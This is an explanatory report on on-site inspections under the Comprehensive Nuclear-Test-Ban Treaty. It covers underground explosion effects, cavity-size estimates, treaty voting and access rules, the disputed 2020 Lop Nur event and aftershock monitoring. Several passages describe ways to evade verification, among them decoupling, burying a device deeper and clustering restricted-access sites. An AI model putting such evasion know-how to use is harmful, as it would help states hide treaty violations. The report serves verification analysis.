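# Geophysical techniques in on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and their lessons for an AI agreement

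## What an underground nuclear explosion leaves behind

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions anywhere on Earth, for military or peaceful purposes. It opened for signature in September 1996, and 187 states have signed it. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). The CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification, is formally a Preparatory Commission until the treaty enters into force. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine as China, North Korea, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened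 to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

The treaty's monitoring network, the International Monitoring System, is already working, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified. They record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion down to a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT. On 22 June 2020 it recorded two seismic events well below that limit, 12 seconds apart, in western China. US officials say that China tested a nuclear device that day, with a seismic magnitude of about 2.75 (*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Arms Control Today). China denies testing. CTBTO replied that nobody could assess the cause of the two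 events with confidence from these data alone. The Washington think tank CSIS examined satellite images and found nothing conclusive for or against the allegation (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*).

Once the treaty is in force, a state party will be able to request an on-site inspection in such cases. Inspectors would search on the ground within an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres. The evidence they could find depends on what the explosion does to the rock.

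### From detonation to rubble

Weapons scientists know well what an underground nuclear explosion does to the surrounding rock, because they spent decades setting off devices underground and then drilling and tunnelling back to look. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the 1989 report *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the timing. Within a microsecond, the device releases its energy, temperatures climb as high as 100 million degrees Celsius, and a shock wave starts moving outward. Within tens of milliseconds, the surrounding rock has vaporised. The amount depends on the type of rock. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) gives 69 tonnes of vapour per kiloton of yield (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) in dry granite, 107 in alluvium (loose sediment)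 and 150 in rock salt. The explosion also melts four to six times as much rock as it vaporises.

The bubble of steam and rock vapour drives the walls outward and leaves a cavity. The cavity stops growing after a few tenths of a second, when the gas pressure has dropped to roughly the weight of the rock overhead. The surrounding rock, which the shock has pushed outward, then springs back and locks into a compressed shell. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this shell to a stone arch, and it is one reason a deep explosion need not leak. Leaks matter to the monitoring network because radioactive gas is the only signal that distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one at a distance. Adushkin and Leith note that the negotiators' benchmark for the radionuclide stations was a one-kiloton explosion that vented a tenth of its radioactive gas within 12 hours. If a test leaks less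 gas in that time, the network may detect only its seismic signal.

The shock crushes the rock around the cavity and only cracks it farther out. Soviet scientists dug into the ground after tests and measured how far each zone reached. For one kiloton at Degelen, a mountain in Kazakhstan, Adushkin and Leith put the limit of crushing at 20 to 25 metres from the shot point and the limit of new fractures at 35 to 40 metres. At nearby Balapan the fractures reached about 50 metres. American estimates vary much more. Drill cores in Nevada showed tiny fractures out to only two cavity radii, while seismic recordings pointed to weakened rock as far as 500 feet (about 150 metres) for one kiloton, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The two methods may well measure different things, since rock can lose strength without cracks that show up in a core. The extent of the damage matters to an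 inspector because the damaged zone is a much bigger target than the cavity inside it.

After a few seconds the molten rock starts to collect in a puddle on the cavity floor, where it hardens with most of the radioactive products inside. The gas cools and its pressure falls until it can no longer hold up the roof, which breaks and drops into the void. The void moves upward as rubble falls through it, leaving a column of broken rock called a rubble chimney. The collapse usually begins within hours, though it can take days or months. It ends when the loose rubble, which takes up more room than solid rock, has filled the space, or when the chimney reaches rock strong enough to bridge the gap. If neither happens, the chimney reaches the surface and the ground sinks into a saucer-shaped crater.

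An underground nuclear explosion may leave little trace on the surface. Pawloski (2012), in *Evaluation of Cavity Collapse and Surface Crater Formation*, reviewed one such American test, Salut, for colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who wanted to try out inspection techniques at its site. Salut exploded 608 metres under Pahute Mesa, Nevada, in June 1985, and its cavity collapsed 10 hours and 17 minutes later. Cables and instruments in the hole failed one after another as the collapse rose. It stopped about 270 or 280 metres below the surface, or perhaps at 200. The surface had only minor cracks, and it did not change when 27 later tests shook the mesa.

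Pawloski's rule of thumb for Pahute Mesa divides the depth in metres by the cube root of the yield in kilotons. When the result was below 118, the collapse reached the surface. Above 132 it stayed underground, and between those values the outcome depended on the site. Salut's value is 114 if its yield was 150 kilotons, the top of the published range, so it should have left a crater, but it did not. Pawloski suggests that a layer of strong volcanic rock stopped the collapse. A smaller yield would also explain the missing crater, since a yield of 90 kilotons would give a value of 136. A state that wants to avoid a crater can bury its device deeper.

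### The size of the cavity

A widely used formula gives the cavity's radius from the yield and the depth. Pawloski published this version for Nevada in 1999:

$$R = \frac{70.2\, W^{1/3}}{(\rho h)^{1/4}}$$

Here $R$ is the cavity's radius in metres, $W$ the yield in kilotons, $\rho$ the average density of the overlying rock in grams per cubic centimetre and $h$ the depth in metres. The formula follows from the physics of an expanding gas. The mass of vaporized rock is proportional to the yield, so at a given final pressure the cavity's volume is too, and its radius is proportional to the cube root of the yield. The cavity stops growing at a pressure set by the weight of the rock above, which is proportional to $\rho h$. A gas that expands without losing heat keeps $PV^{\gamma}$ constant, where $P$ is pressure and $V$ is volume, so the radius is proportional to $(\rho h)^{-1/(3\gamma)}$. With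 $\gamma = 4/3$, a reasonable value for hot steam, the exponent is $-1/4$.

For a one-kiloton explosion 200 metres down, slightly deeper than the American minimum of 600 feet (183 metres), under rock of density 2.2, $\rho h$ is 440. Its fourth root is 4.58, which gives a cavity with a radius of 15.3 metres and a volume of about 15,000 cubic metres. Halving the yield to 500 tonnes, the network's threshold, reduces the radius only to about 12 metres. By Pawloski's other rule of thumb, a chimney rises 5.5 cavity radii, give or take two, so the one-kiloton explosion would produce a chimney between 54 and 115 metres tall. Its top would be at least 80 metres below the surface, and there would be no crater.

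Other published figures differ. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates the radius as 55 feet times the cube root of the yield, with no term for depth, which gives 17 metres for one kiloton. CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques* also gives 17 metres for one kiloton at 200 metres, but as the *diameter*. That could be a mistake, or it could be a reasonable figure for hard rock, since Soviet measurements put the radius at 7 to 10 metres at Degelen, compared with 10 to 14 at Balapan. A radius of 8.5 metres instead of 15.3 cuts the volume nearly sixfold, to about 2,600 cubic metres. An inspection team that knew the yield exactly would therefore still be unsure of the cavity's size.

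### What fades and what lasts

Broken rock keeps settling after the explosion, producing small aftershocks. Their number drops quickly over days and weeks, so the CTBTO wants seismometers in place at the start of an inspection.

The radioactive gases decay at fixed rates. Inspectors would look mainly for radioactive xenon, which fission produces, and argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, and argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days. Sixty days after the explosion, roughly 30 percent of the argon-37 remains, but less than one part in two thousand of the xenon-133 does.

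The gas also has to reach the surface before anyone can sample it. Adushkin and Leith describe the pores of the shattered rock as a reservoir that soaks up gas, and they mention slow, late seeps with changes in atmospheric pressure. So gas may be absent from the soil in the first days and too weak to measure some months later. Researchers were still studying how much gas arrives, and when, in 2013, when *An Overview of Comprehensive Inspection Technologies Under Investigation* (National Security Technologies) described field trials of gas migration at an old American test site.

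Other traces last for decades. The chimney is effectively permanent, as is any void left at its top. The shock can also disturb the water table, as can water draining into the chimney's rubble. The water table may take years to recover, depending on how easily water moves through the rock.

A nuclear test also leaves hardware underground. A typical American test in a drilled hole had between 50 and 250 diagnostic cables running down it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Some tunnel tests used a pipe 1,000 feet long or more, up to about 10 feet wide at the far end. The weapons laboratories that ran these tests wanted as much data as possible and had nothing to hide from inspectors. A state testing in secret could use far fewer cables and dig up the ones near the surface afterwards.

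### Contrasts and anomalies

Inspectors use geophysical methods to look for these lasting traces from the surface or from the air. The treaty allows most of these methods only in the later stage of an inspection. Each one depends on a contrast, a physical property that differs between the target and the ground around it. A void is less dense than rock, so gravity is very slightly weaker above it. Iron distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Metal and wet ground conduct electricity better than dry rock, and seismic waves travel more slowly through rubble than through solid stone. The surveyor maps the property across an area and looks for an anomaly, a spot where it differs from what the surrounding ground would suggest.

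Distance weakens all these signals. About 33,000 tonnes of rock are missing from the 15,000-cubic-metre cavity. At a depth of 200 metres, this reduces gravity directly overhead by about 5.5 microgal (a microgal is about a billionth of the Earth's surface gravity). At 100 metres the reduction would be 22 microgal, because gravity falls with the square of the distance. The smaller hard-rock cavity at 200 metres would reduce gravity by about 1 microgal. The actual reductions would be smaller, since the rock that the explosion pushed outward is still nearby and offsets part of the loss. The magnetic field of a compact iron object falls faster, with the cube of the distance, so magnetic surveys work best for objects buried near the surface.

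The other difficulty is that natural features can resemble the traces of an explosion. A limestone cave is a void, basalt is magnetic, and wet clay conducts electricity about as well as disturbed groundwater does. Inspectors will rarely have a survey from before the explosion, so they have to judge what the undisturbed ground would have looked like from the ground next to it, which may be little help in complicated terrain. Using several methods on the same spot helps, because a natural feature that resembles a cavity in density may differ from it in electrical conductivity or seismic speed.

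### Why the proof is radioactive

Even a perfect image of a cavity and chimney would not show that the explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion also makes a cavity, and old mines collapse into rubble. The evidence comes from the radioactive atoms that a nuclear explosion leaves behind, especially argon-37. Cosmic rays produce traces of argon-37 in soil, so CTBTO's *On-site inspections* (2009) goes too far in stating that it does not occur naturally, but an amount well above that background is hard to explain innocently. Argon-37 also decays quickly enough that none would remain from an old test, whereas caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, may be fallout from the 1960s.

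Physicists have also proposed testing for fission by detecting neutrinos, which pass straight through rock. In *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield*, Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a detector would have to be to put an upper limit on the fission yield of an explosion up to 100 kilometres away. But the detector collects its data in the ten seconds after the detonation, so inspectors who arrive weeks later still need samples. Such a detector would suit a state that wanted to reassure others about a planned chemical explosion at its own test site.

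Geophysics helps inspectors decide where to take those samples. The example cavity covers about 735 square metres seen from above, less than a millionth of a full-sized inspection area. Inspectors have to do most of the narrowing with aftershock monitoring and radiation surveys, because geophysical surveys are slow and, as CTBTO puts it, "cover very limited areas". Geophysical surveys are most useful over the last kilometre or so of the search, especially if the team asks to drill, which requires the approval of the treaty's Executive Council. The most conclusive sample is the hardened melt on the cavity floor. American weapons scientists used to drill for it to find out how well a device had worked, but they already knew where to drill.

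## The inspection rights written into the treaty

Inspectors' chances of narrowing 1,000 square kilometres down to a place worth drilling depend partly on how soon they arrive, how long they can stay and which instruments they can use. Diplomats negotiated those terms in Geneva between 1994 and 1996 and set them out in Article IV of the treaty and Part II of its Protocol. Inspections were the last issue they settled, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the talks. Governments wanted to be able to catch cheating, but also to keep foreigners away from their own military and commercial secrets.

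### What counts as evidence

Any state party can request an inspection on another's territory, or in a place that no state controls, such as the open ocean. The only purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, to gather facts that help identify who carried it out. States should try asking each other first, and a state that is asked has 48 hours to answer. A state can request an inspection without asking first if its request explains why.

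The request has to give the estimated time, location and depth of the event, with margins of error, and all the data behind the suspicion. It also has to propose an inspection area on a map. The area must be in one piece and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction.

The negotiators fought hard over whether the data could come from "national technical means", a loose term for a state's own monitoring, which can cover anything from seismometers to spy satellites and intercepted messages. Nobody objected to data from the International Monitoring System, which every state party can see. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude such monitoring by individual states, since only a few rich states have much of it. Pakistan's foreign minister spoke of his country's "historical experience of undue harassment" and warned that such information could be selective and unreliable.

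The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker". A cheat could work out the international network's detection threshold and design a test to stay below it, but could not be sure what American satellites would detect. The Acronym Institute adds a domestic reason. Officials in Washington had heard that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable, which would have hurt its chances in the Senate.

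Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, found wording that both sides accepted. A request can use data from the network, a state's own technical information, or both, as long as the state obtained its information in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". Russia understood this to exclude espionage. On that reading, a government could use a spy's tip to decide where to look, but would need other evidence for its request.

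### Nine days from request to first measurement

Suppose a request reaches the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the organization's staff, in Vienna at noon on day 0. The Director-General has two hours to acknowledge it, six hours to pass it to the accused state and 24 hours to send it to all the other state parties. The staff start preparing as soon as the request is complete, before the Council votes. The Director-General also asks the accused state for an explanation, which it must give within 72 hours. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, by noon on day 4.

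If the Council approves, the Director-General sends a team of at most 40 people (more if they drill), none of them citizens of the accusing or the accused state. Each state can reject individual inspectors when their names first go on a standing list, and it can object to them later with 30 days' notice. Once it knows an inspection is coming, it can no longer remove anyone from the team. The inspected state gets at least 24 hours' notice. The team must reach the country by day 6, and the state then has 36 hours to bring it to the inspection area. Work must begin within 72 hours of the team's arrival, so by day 9 at the latest.

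This timetable was a response to US negotiators, who argued that if the Council had to vote, politicking would use up time in which evidence could disappear. The deadlines limit the delay, but some evidence would still be lost. Even if a state made its request on the day of the explosion, only about 30 percent of the xenon-133 would remain by day 9. In practice, somebody would first have to notice the event, analyse it and persuade a government to act, and Article IV sets no deadline for these steps.

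The inspection can last 60 days from the Council's approval, so it ends by day 64. Travel and preparation can take up the first five of the 60 days. The team must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, by day 29, and the Council can end the inspection within the next 72 hours. If it does not, the continuation period begins by day 32, which leaves the team about a month for everything it could not do earlier. The team can also ask for up to 70 more days, which would extend the inspection to day 134, when about 7 percent of the argon-37 would be left.

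### Thirty votes to start, twenty-six to stop

An inspection can start only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote for it. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all members, 26, vote to end it, so an abstention then has the same effect as a vote to continue.

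Negotiators called these two kinds of rule "green light" and "red light". Under a green-light rule, an inspection needs the approval of enough members, while under a red-light rule it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. The United States wanted a red light from the beginning, so that a team could leave at once unless a majority objected. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and a number of non-aligned states worried more about harassment and spying. They wanted a green light with a majority of two-thirds or three-quarters, which would be 34 or 39 votes in a Council of 51.

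Australia and Iran each wrote a complete model treaty in early 1996, and both drafts split the inspection into two phases. Under Iran's draft, only data from the international network could trigger the first phase, which would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objected. Under Australia's draft, a request backed by network data would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it (a "red light" procedure), while a request that relied only on a state's own information would need the Council's approval (a "green light" procedure). Both drafts required a two-thirds vote to move on to the second, more intrusive phase.

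The final treaty kept the two phases but swapped their rules, so that an inspection is hard to start and fairly easy to continue. An accused state therefore has its best chance of stopping an inspection at the beginning, when the evidence is thinnest. After that, its allies need 26 votes to end the inspection, within three days of the inspectors' own report.

The 30-vote threshold came from a late bargain between the United States and China. Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 set a simple majority, 26 votes, which the Americans disliked but could "live with". China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, objected that sending inspectors was a matter of substance, which under the treaty requires a two-thirds majority. Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three-fifths, or 31 votes, but the United States held out for a simple majority until August, when Sha made clear that China could not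 sign without a concession. The two governments then settled on 30. Ramaker had already declared the negotiations over, so he presented the change as one of several "procedural" modifications. According to the Acronym Institute, it was the only substantive amendment to his June text.

Those four extra votes could matter, because no region has many seats on the Council. Africa has ten, and so does the region made up of North America and Western Europe. Latin America and the Caribbean has nine, and South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East has eight. Eastern Europe has seven, as does the Middle East and South Asia. The accusing and accused states may join the debate but may not vote. If a Western member made the request and the other nine Western members supported it, the request would still need 21 votes from other regions.

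Extending the inspection beyond 60 days and drilling also require approval, but from only 26 Council members, and the Council has 72 hours to decide on each request. Drilling, the most intrusive thing the inspectors can do, therefore takes fewer votes than starting the inspection did. If the team itself recommends during the continuation period that the inspection end, it ends unless two-thirds of the Council votes to continue it.

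Besides requiring a vote, the treaty discourages frivolous requests with penalties. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. A state that asks in good faith and loses the vote does not face these penalties. That seems sensible, since weak signals most need an inspection and are also the most likely to have come from earthquakes.

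### Techniques in stages

Paragraph 69 of the Protocol lists, in items (a) to (h), the only activities and techniques allowed in an inspection. Paragraph 70 specifies the stage of the inspection at which each one becomes available. Separate paragraphs on overflights limit what the team can carry in an aircraft. The table combines these rules.

| Technique, with its letter in paragraph 69 | On the ground | From the air |
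|---|---|---|
| (a) Position finding | From the start | On the first overflight |
| (b) Visual observation, photography and video | From the start | On the first overflight |
| (b) Multispectral and infrared imaging | From the start | Extra flights, with the state's consent |
| (c) Gamma radiation measurements | From the start | Extra flights, with the state's consent |
| (d) Sampling of solids, liquids and gases | From the start | No equipment on the flight lists |
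| (e) Passive seismic monitoring for aftershocks | From the start | Does not apply |
| (f) Resonance seismometry and active seismic surveys | Continuation period | Does not apply |
| (g) Magnetic field mapping | Continuation period | Extra flights, with the state's consent |
| (g) Gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar, electrical conductivity | Continuation period | No equipment on the flight lists |
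| (h) Drilling for radioactive samples | After a separate vote | Does not apply |

The treaty requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive procedures wherever possible and to go further only when they need to. Gravity, radar and seismic surveys probably count as more intrusive than soil sampling because they can reveal any tunnel or bunker, even one unrelated to nuclear testing, while a soil sample tested only for fission products reveals very little else. This order also mostly suits the evidence, since the team looks first for the traces that fade.

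The drawback is that the team spends its first weeks without the instruments that could locate a cavity, though it may be able to shorten the wait. The progress report is due within 25 days, and the Council's 72 hours start when it receives the report, so a team that reported after 15 days could have its magnetometers and gravity meters at work by day 18 of the inspection. A team that used all 25 days would face a gap that paragraph 70 does not cover, because its right to use the first group of techniques lasts "up to 25 days" and its wider rights begin only when the continuation is approved.

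The team has a right to one overflight programme, of up to 12 hours in total over the inspection area, and should fly it as soon as is practical. On board, it may use field glasses, passive location-finding equipment, video cameras and hand-held still cameras. An aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 1,200 kilometres in 12 hours, enough to cover a full-sized inspection area in parallel lines a little over 800 metres apart, ignoring the turns. An observer flying those lines could spot a road, a drill rig or fresh subsidence, but probably not a few cracks in the ground.

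Extra flights need the inspected state's consent. They can carry equipment for multispectral and infrared imaging, gamma spectroscopy and magnetic field mapping. Of the geophysical methods in (f) and (g), magnetic mapping is therefore the only one the team can realistically use from an aircraft. Paragraph 69 mentions gravity, radar and conductivity measurements "from the air, as appropriate", but they are not on the list of equipment for extra flights. The inspected state can also supply its own aircraft and crew, send up to two representatives along, and restrict the altitude or route near sensitive sites. In exceptional cases it can forbid flights over those sites. No flight may go higher than 1,500 metres above the ground.

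The team can bring only approved equipment. The Conference of the States Parties, the treaty's full membership, has to adopt a list of equipment at its first session, which takes place within 30 days of entry into force. The organization's staff would then certify and seal each instrument, and the inspected state could check the seals at the point of entry. The state could turn away anything uncertified or outside the inspection's mandate, but it could not restrict the use of equipment that passed.

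Since the treaty is not in force, the Conference has never met or approved any instrument. Experts have worked on drafts of an equipment list since at least 2000. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) describes a week in Baden, Austria, when six groups of experts wrote specifications for the techniques of the initial period. They borrowed the format of the list that chemical weapons inspectors use. The entries for photography, position finding and aftershock monitoring were fairly complete by then, but those for multispectral imaging and radionuclide equipment still needed a lot of work. Some older entries were out of date. For example, experts had planned for instant cameras so that the inspected state could see each picture on the spot, but by 2011 inspectors could show the pictures on a digital camera's screen. The list was to be used only for testing and training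 until the Conference approved it.

### Managed access

Russia and Israel were especially concerned about protecting sensitive sites, and the fear of espionage shaped much of the Protocol. Representatives of the inspected state can accompany the inspectors everywhere and insist that their own camera operator take the pictures. They can examine and receive copies of every photograph and measurement, and they can withhold pictures of sensitive places unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must analyse samples on the spot if they can and return any material that turns out to be irrelevant.

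Under the managed access rules, the inspected state can cover equipment with shrouds. It can also hide the full spectrum from a radiation detector by limiting it to showing whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present. Inspectors may not enter buildings until the continuation period, except to pass through one that houses the entrance to a mine or a large cavern. Once that period begins, they can ask to enter a particular building if they can show that they need to and that they cannot do the work from outside.

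The state can also declare restricted-access sites. Each can cover up to 4 square kilometres, and together they can cover up to 50. They must be at least 20 metres apart, with clear boundaries that inspectors can reach. Inspectors may set up instruments up to the boundary and look at all the open ground inside it.

The 50-square-kilometre limit is only 5 percent of a full-sized inspection area, but it stays the same for smaller areas. If the accuser asked for just 100 square kilometres, the inspected state could close half of it, which gives accusers a reason to ask for more ground than they want to search. The state could also place the closed sites close together. Twelve squares, each 2 kilometres on a side, would fit into a block of about 6 by 8 kilometres with 20-metre lanes between them, and the state would still have 2 square kilometres of its allowance left. Inspectors could carry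 their instruments along the lanes, but the middle of each square would be a kilometre away, much too far to detect a small cavity by its gravity.

The state does not have to announce these sites at the start, but it has to present their boundaries by the time the team asks to enter an area that includes one. It could therefore wait to see where the inspectors were heading, although they would also learn something if it closed a site at that moment.

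Inspectors may still be able to enter a closed site, but they must first make every reasonable effort to do their work outside it. If they then "demonstrate credibly" to the inspected state that they have to go in, the Protocol requires the state to admit some of them for specific tasks, on terms that the two sides negotiate. But the state also has the right to make the final decision on any access, so it judges whether the inspectors' case is credible, and nobody on the ground can overrule it.

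In return, when the inspected state restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, and it must not use managed access to hide a violation. The Protocol does not list the alternatives, so the two sides would have to work them out during the inspection. The inspectors' recourse against a refusal is to record it in their report, which must describe how much access they had, what alternatives the state offered and how well it cooperated. The state has only 48 hours to comment on the draft. The Council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty, and it can take the matter to the Conference or, in urgent cases, to the United Nations.

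This is weaker than a right to enter, but it is hard to see how the negotiators could have got more. A state with a real secret to protect would have refused to sign a stronger treaty, and a state hiding a nuclear test would refuse entry whatever the text said. The provision's practical value depends on whether a refusal would look bad enough to persuade 26 governments to approve drilling nearby. The Acronym Institute notes that the compromise did not meet all the concerns of Russia and Israel.

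### The allegation about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. The US delegation asked the Conference, which had negotiated the treaty, to record his remarks as an official document, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). DiNanno also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), he alleged that China had used "decoupling" at its Lop Nur test site to hide what it was doing.

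Decoupling means setting off the device in a large cavity dug beforehand, so that the surrounding rock absorbs less of the shock and the seismic signal is weaker. Arms Control Today cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, which put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The review put the expected factor at 20 to 40 in harder rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur. At those factors, a 400-tonne explosion would produce the seismic signal of a 10- to 20-tonne one, far below the network's threshold.

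China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear testing. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

CTBTO (2026) responded on the day of DiNanno's speech that its network had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the alleged test's time, 09:18 GMT, and its magnitude. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion", as OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports. That same day, CTBTO disclosed the two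 small events whose cause it could not determine. CTBTO's two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor too weak to classify. But a single explosion would account for only one of the two events.

The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal at the same time in its own analysis. The compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it sideways. Explosions tend to produce that pattern, but some earthquakes do too, and NORSAR had good data from only one station. Its head of seismology and verification, Ben Dando, told reporters that the evidence was inconclusive.

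In a separate study, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of the international network's data for signals that resembled those of past events in the region. This kind of matching can find events about ten times weaker than the usual methods can. Kitov found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, mostly in places with known activity. Most came during working hours, which suggests mining. Kitov had the date of the alleged test but not the time, so the study does not examine the 09:18 signal. The past events used as templates all dated from 2003 or later, so they included none of China's declared tests, the last of which was in 1996. Recordings of actual tests at Lop Nur would make better templates. Arms Control Today cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought such templates might reveal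 new explosions there of a few tonnes or less.

None of this proves or rules out the American claim. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an assessment by the German foreign policy institute SWP, also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive, but notes that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation and urges Germany to take the possibility of a test seriously. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that Washington suspects in China.

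An inspection is meant for this sort of dispute, but nobody could request one. The treaty is not in force, so there is no Executive Council to receive a request and no approved equipment to send. The two governments had only ordinary diplomacy. The Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that Yeaw was due to meet the Chinese delegation in Geneva later in February. China had no obligation to answer his questions within 48 hours.

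Even if the treaty had been in force in 2020, requesting an inspection would have been difficult. The evidence would have qualified, since a request can combine network data with a state's own. But the two locations that CTBTO published are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and an inspection area can be at most 50 kilometres across. The accuser would have had to pick one location or argue that the estimates were off, which is quite possible with signals this weak. It could not have requested inspections of both at once, because no state has to accept simultaneous inspections. It would also have needed 30 votes to approve an inspection based on a magnitude 2.75 tremor.

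If the nine remaining states ratified the treaty now, an inspection would probably still not cover the 2020 event. The purpose of an inspection is to establish whether an explosion violated the ban in Article I, which was not in force in June 2020. Even if an inspection did cover the event, any argon-37 would have decayed by now, so inspectors at Lop Nur would have to look for a cavity at a site where China had already tested for decades.

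## Seismic methods: aftershocks, resonance and active surveys

Aftershock monitoring is the only geophysical technique that inspectors can use from their first day in the field. They have to use it to narrow the inspection area to a few places worth a closer look before the aftershocks die away. They cannot use resonance seismometry or active seismic surveys to look for the cavity and the rubble until the continuation period.

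### Recording very small tremors

The CTBTO's Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System consists of small groups of portable seismometers called mini-arrays. Each mini-array has a central seismometer that records ground motion in three directions. Three more seismometers form a triangle around it, about 100 metres away, and record only vertical motion. According to *Nanoseismic monitoring platforms*, such an array weighs about 35 kilograms, and one person can have it recording within 15 to 30 minutes of arriving.

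The CTBTO describes a network of about 40 mini-arrays, while *Locating aftershocks using sparse PSM networks* (Häfner, Joswig and Walter, 2025) gives about 50 for a full network. In a full-sized inspection area, 40 arrays on a square grid would be 5 kilometres apart, so no point would be more than about 3.5 kilometres from the nearest array.

The arrays need to be that close together because the smallest aftershocks of interest have a magnitude of about −2. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so events smaller than the one that defines zero have negative values. In *Seismic Aftershock Monitoring system (SAMS) der CTBTO*, Joswig notes that the smallest earthquake people can feel, with a magnitude of about 3, releases some 30 million times as much energy as a magnitude −2 event. He estimates from the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan that an array could detect a magnitude −2 event 3 to 4 kilometres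 away, but only at certain times. A 5-kilometre grid therefore leaves almost no margin.

Setting up the network takes time the team can hardly spare. Labak, Arndt and Villagran (2009) report in *Seismic aftershock monitoring for on-site inspection purposes* that ten seismologists in Kazakhstan installed most of 30 mini-arrays in four days. The arrays covered about 80 percent of the inspection area. Ten people would be a quarter of a full inspection team. Häfner and colleagues accept that a full network may not be feasible in difficult terrain or with little time, and propose a sparser one with carefully chosen sites. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (2015) reports that steep ground and limited resources were already a problem in Jordan in 2014.

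Wind, traffic and machinery can easily drown out an aftershock of magnitude −2. Joswig notes that an ordinary network for small earthquakes needs a signal about five times as strong as the noise, whereas inspectors have to work with signals barely stronger than the noise. A simple alarm would be unreliable, because passing lorries would also trigger any alarm sensitive enough to catch the aftershocks. Analysts instead look through charts of the signal's strength at each frequency over time. Small earthquakes, vehicles and sonic booms leave different shapes on these charts, even when the earthquake is hard to see in the raw recording. Häfner and colleagues designed an image-recognition program to search for these shapes without the large sets of examples that machine learning usually needs, since few recordings of real explosion aftershocks exist.

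Analysts found 360 events in nine days of recordings from 2008, although heavy rain and strong wind spoiled the first three days. Most were earthquakes or other disturbances outside the inspection area. Fifteen were inside it or may have been, since the margins of error for some of their locations crossed the boundary. In a real inspection, the team would have had to work out what caused each of the 15.

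### From arrival times to a place on the map

An earthquake or aftershock sends out compressional waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves). The two set off together, so the delay between them grows with distance, much as the gap between lightning and thunder does. If $\Delta t$ is the delay and $v_P$ and $v_S$ are the two speeds, the distance $d$ to the source is

$$d = \frac{\Delta t}{1/v_S - 1/v_P}$$

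If P waves travel through the local rock at 4,000 metres a second and S waves at 2,310, each second between their arrivals corresponds to about 5.5 kilometres between the source and the array. An S wave that arrives half a second after the P wave therefore comes from a source 2.7 kilometres away.

The array also shows the direction of the source, because a P wave reaches the near side measurably earlier than the far side. The wave takes 25 milliseconds to travel 100 metres, and the seismometers take a sample every 2 milliseconds (500 a second). An error of one sample can change the estimated direction by nearly 5 degrees, which moves the estimated source about 220 metres at this distance. A 10 percent error in the wave speed would move it another 270 metres, towards the array or away from it.

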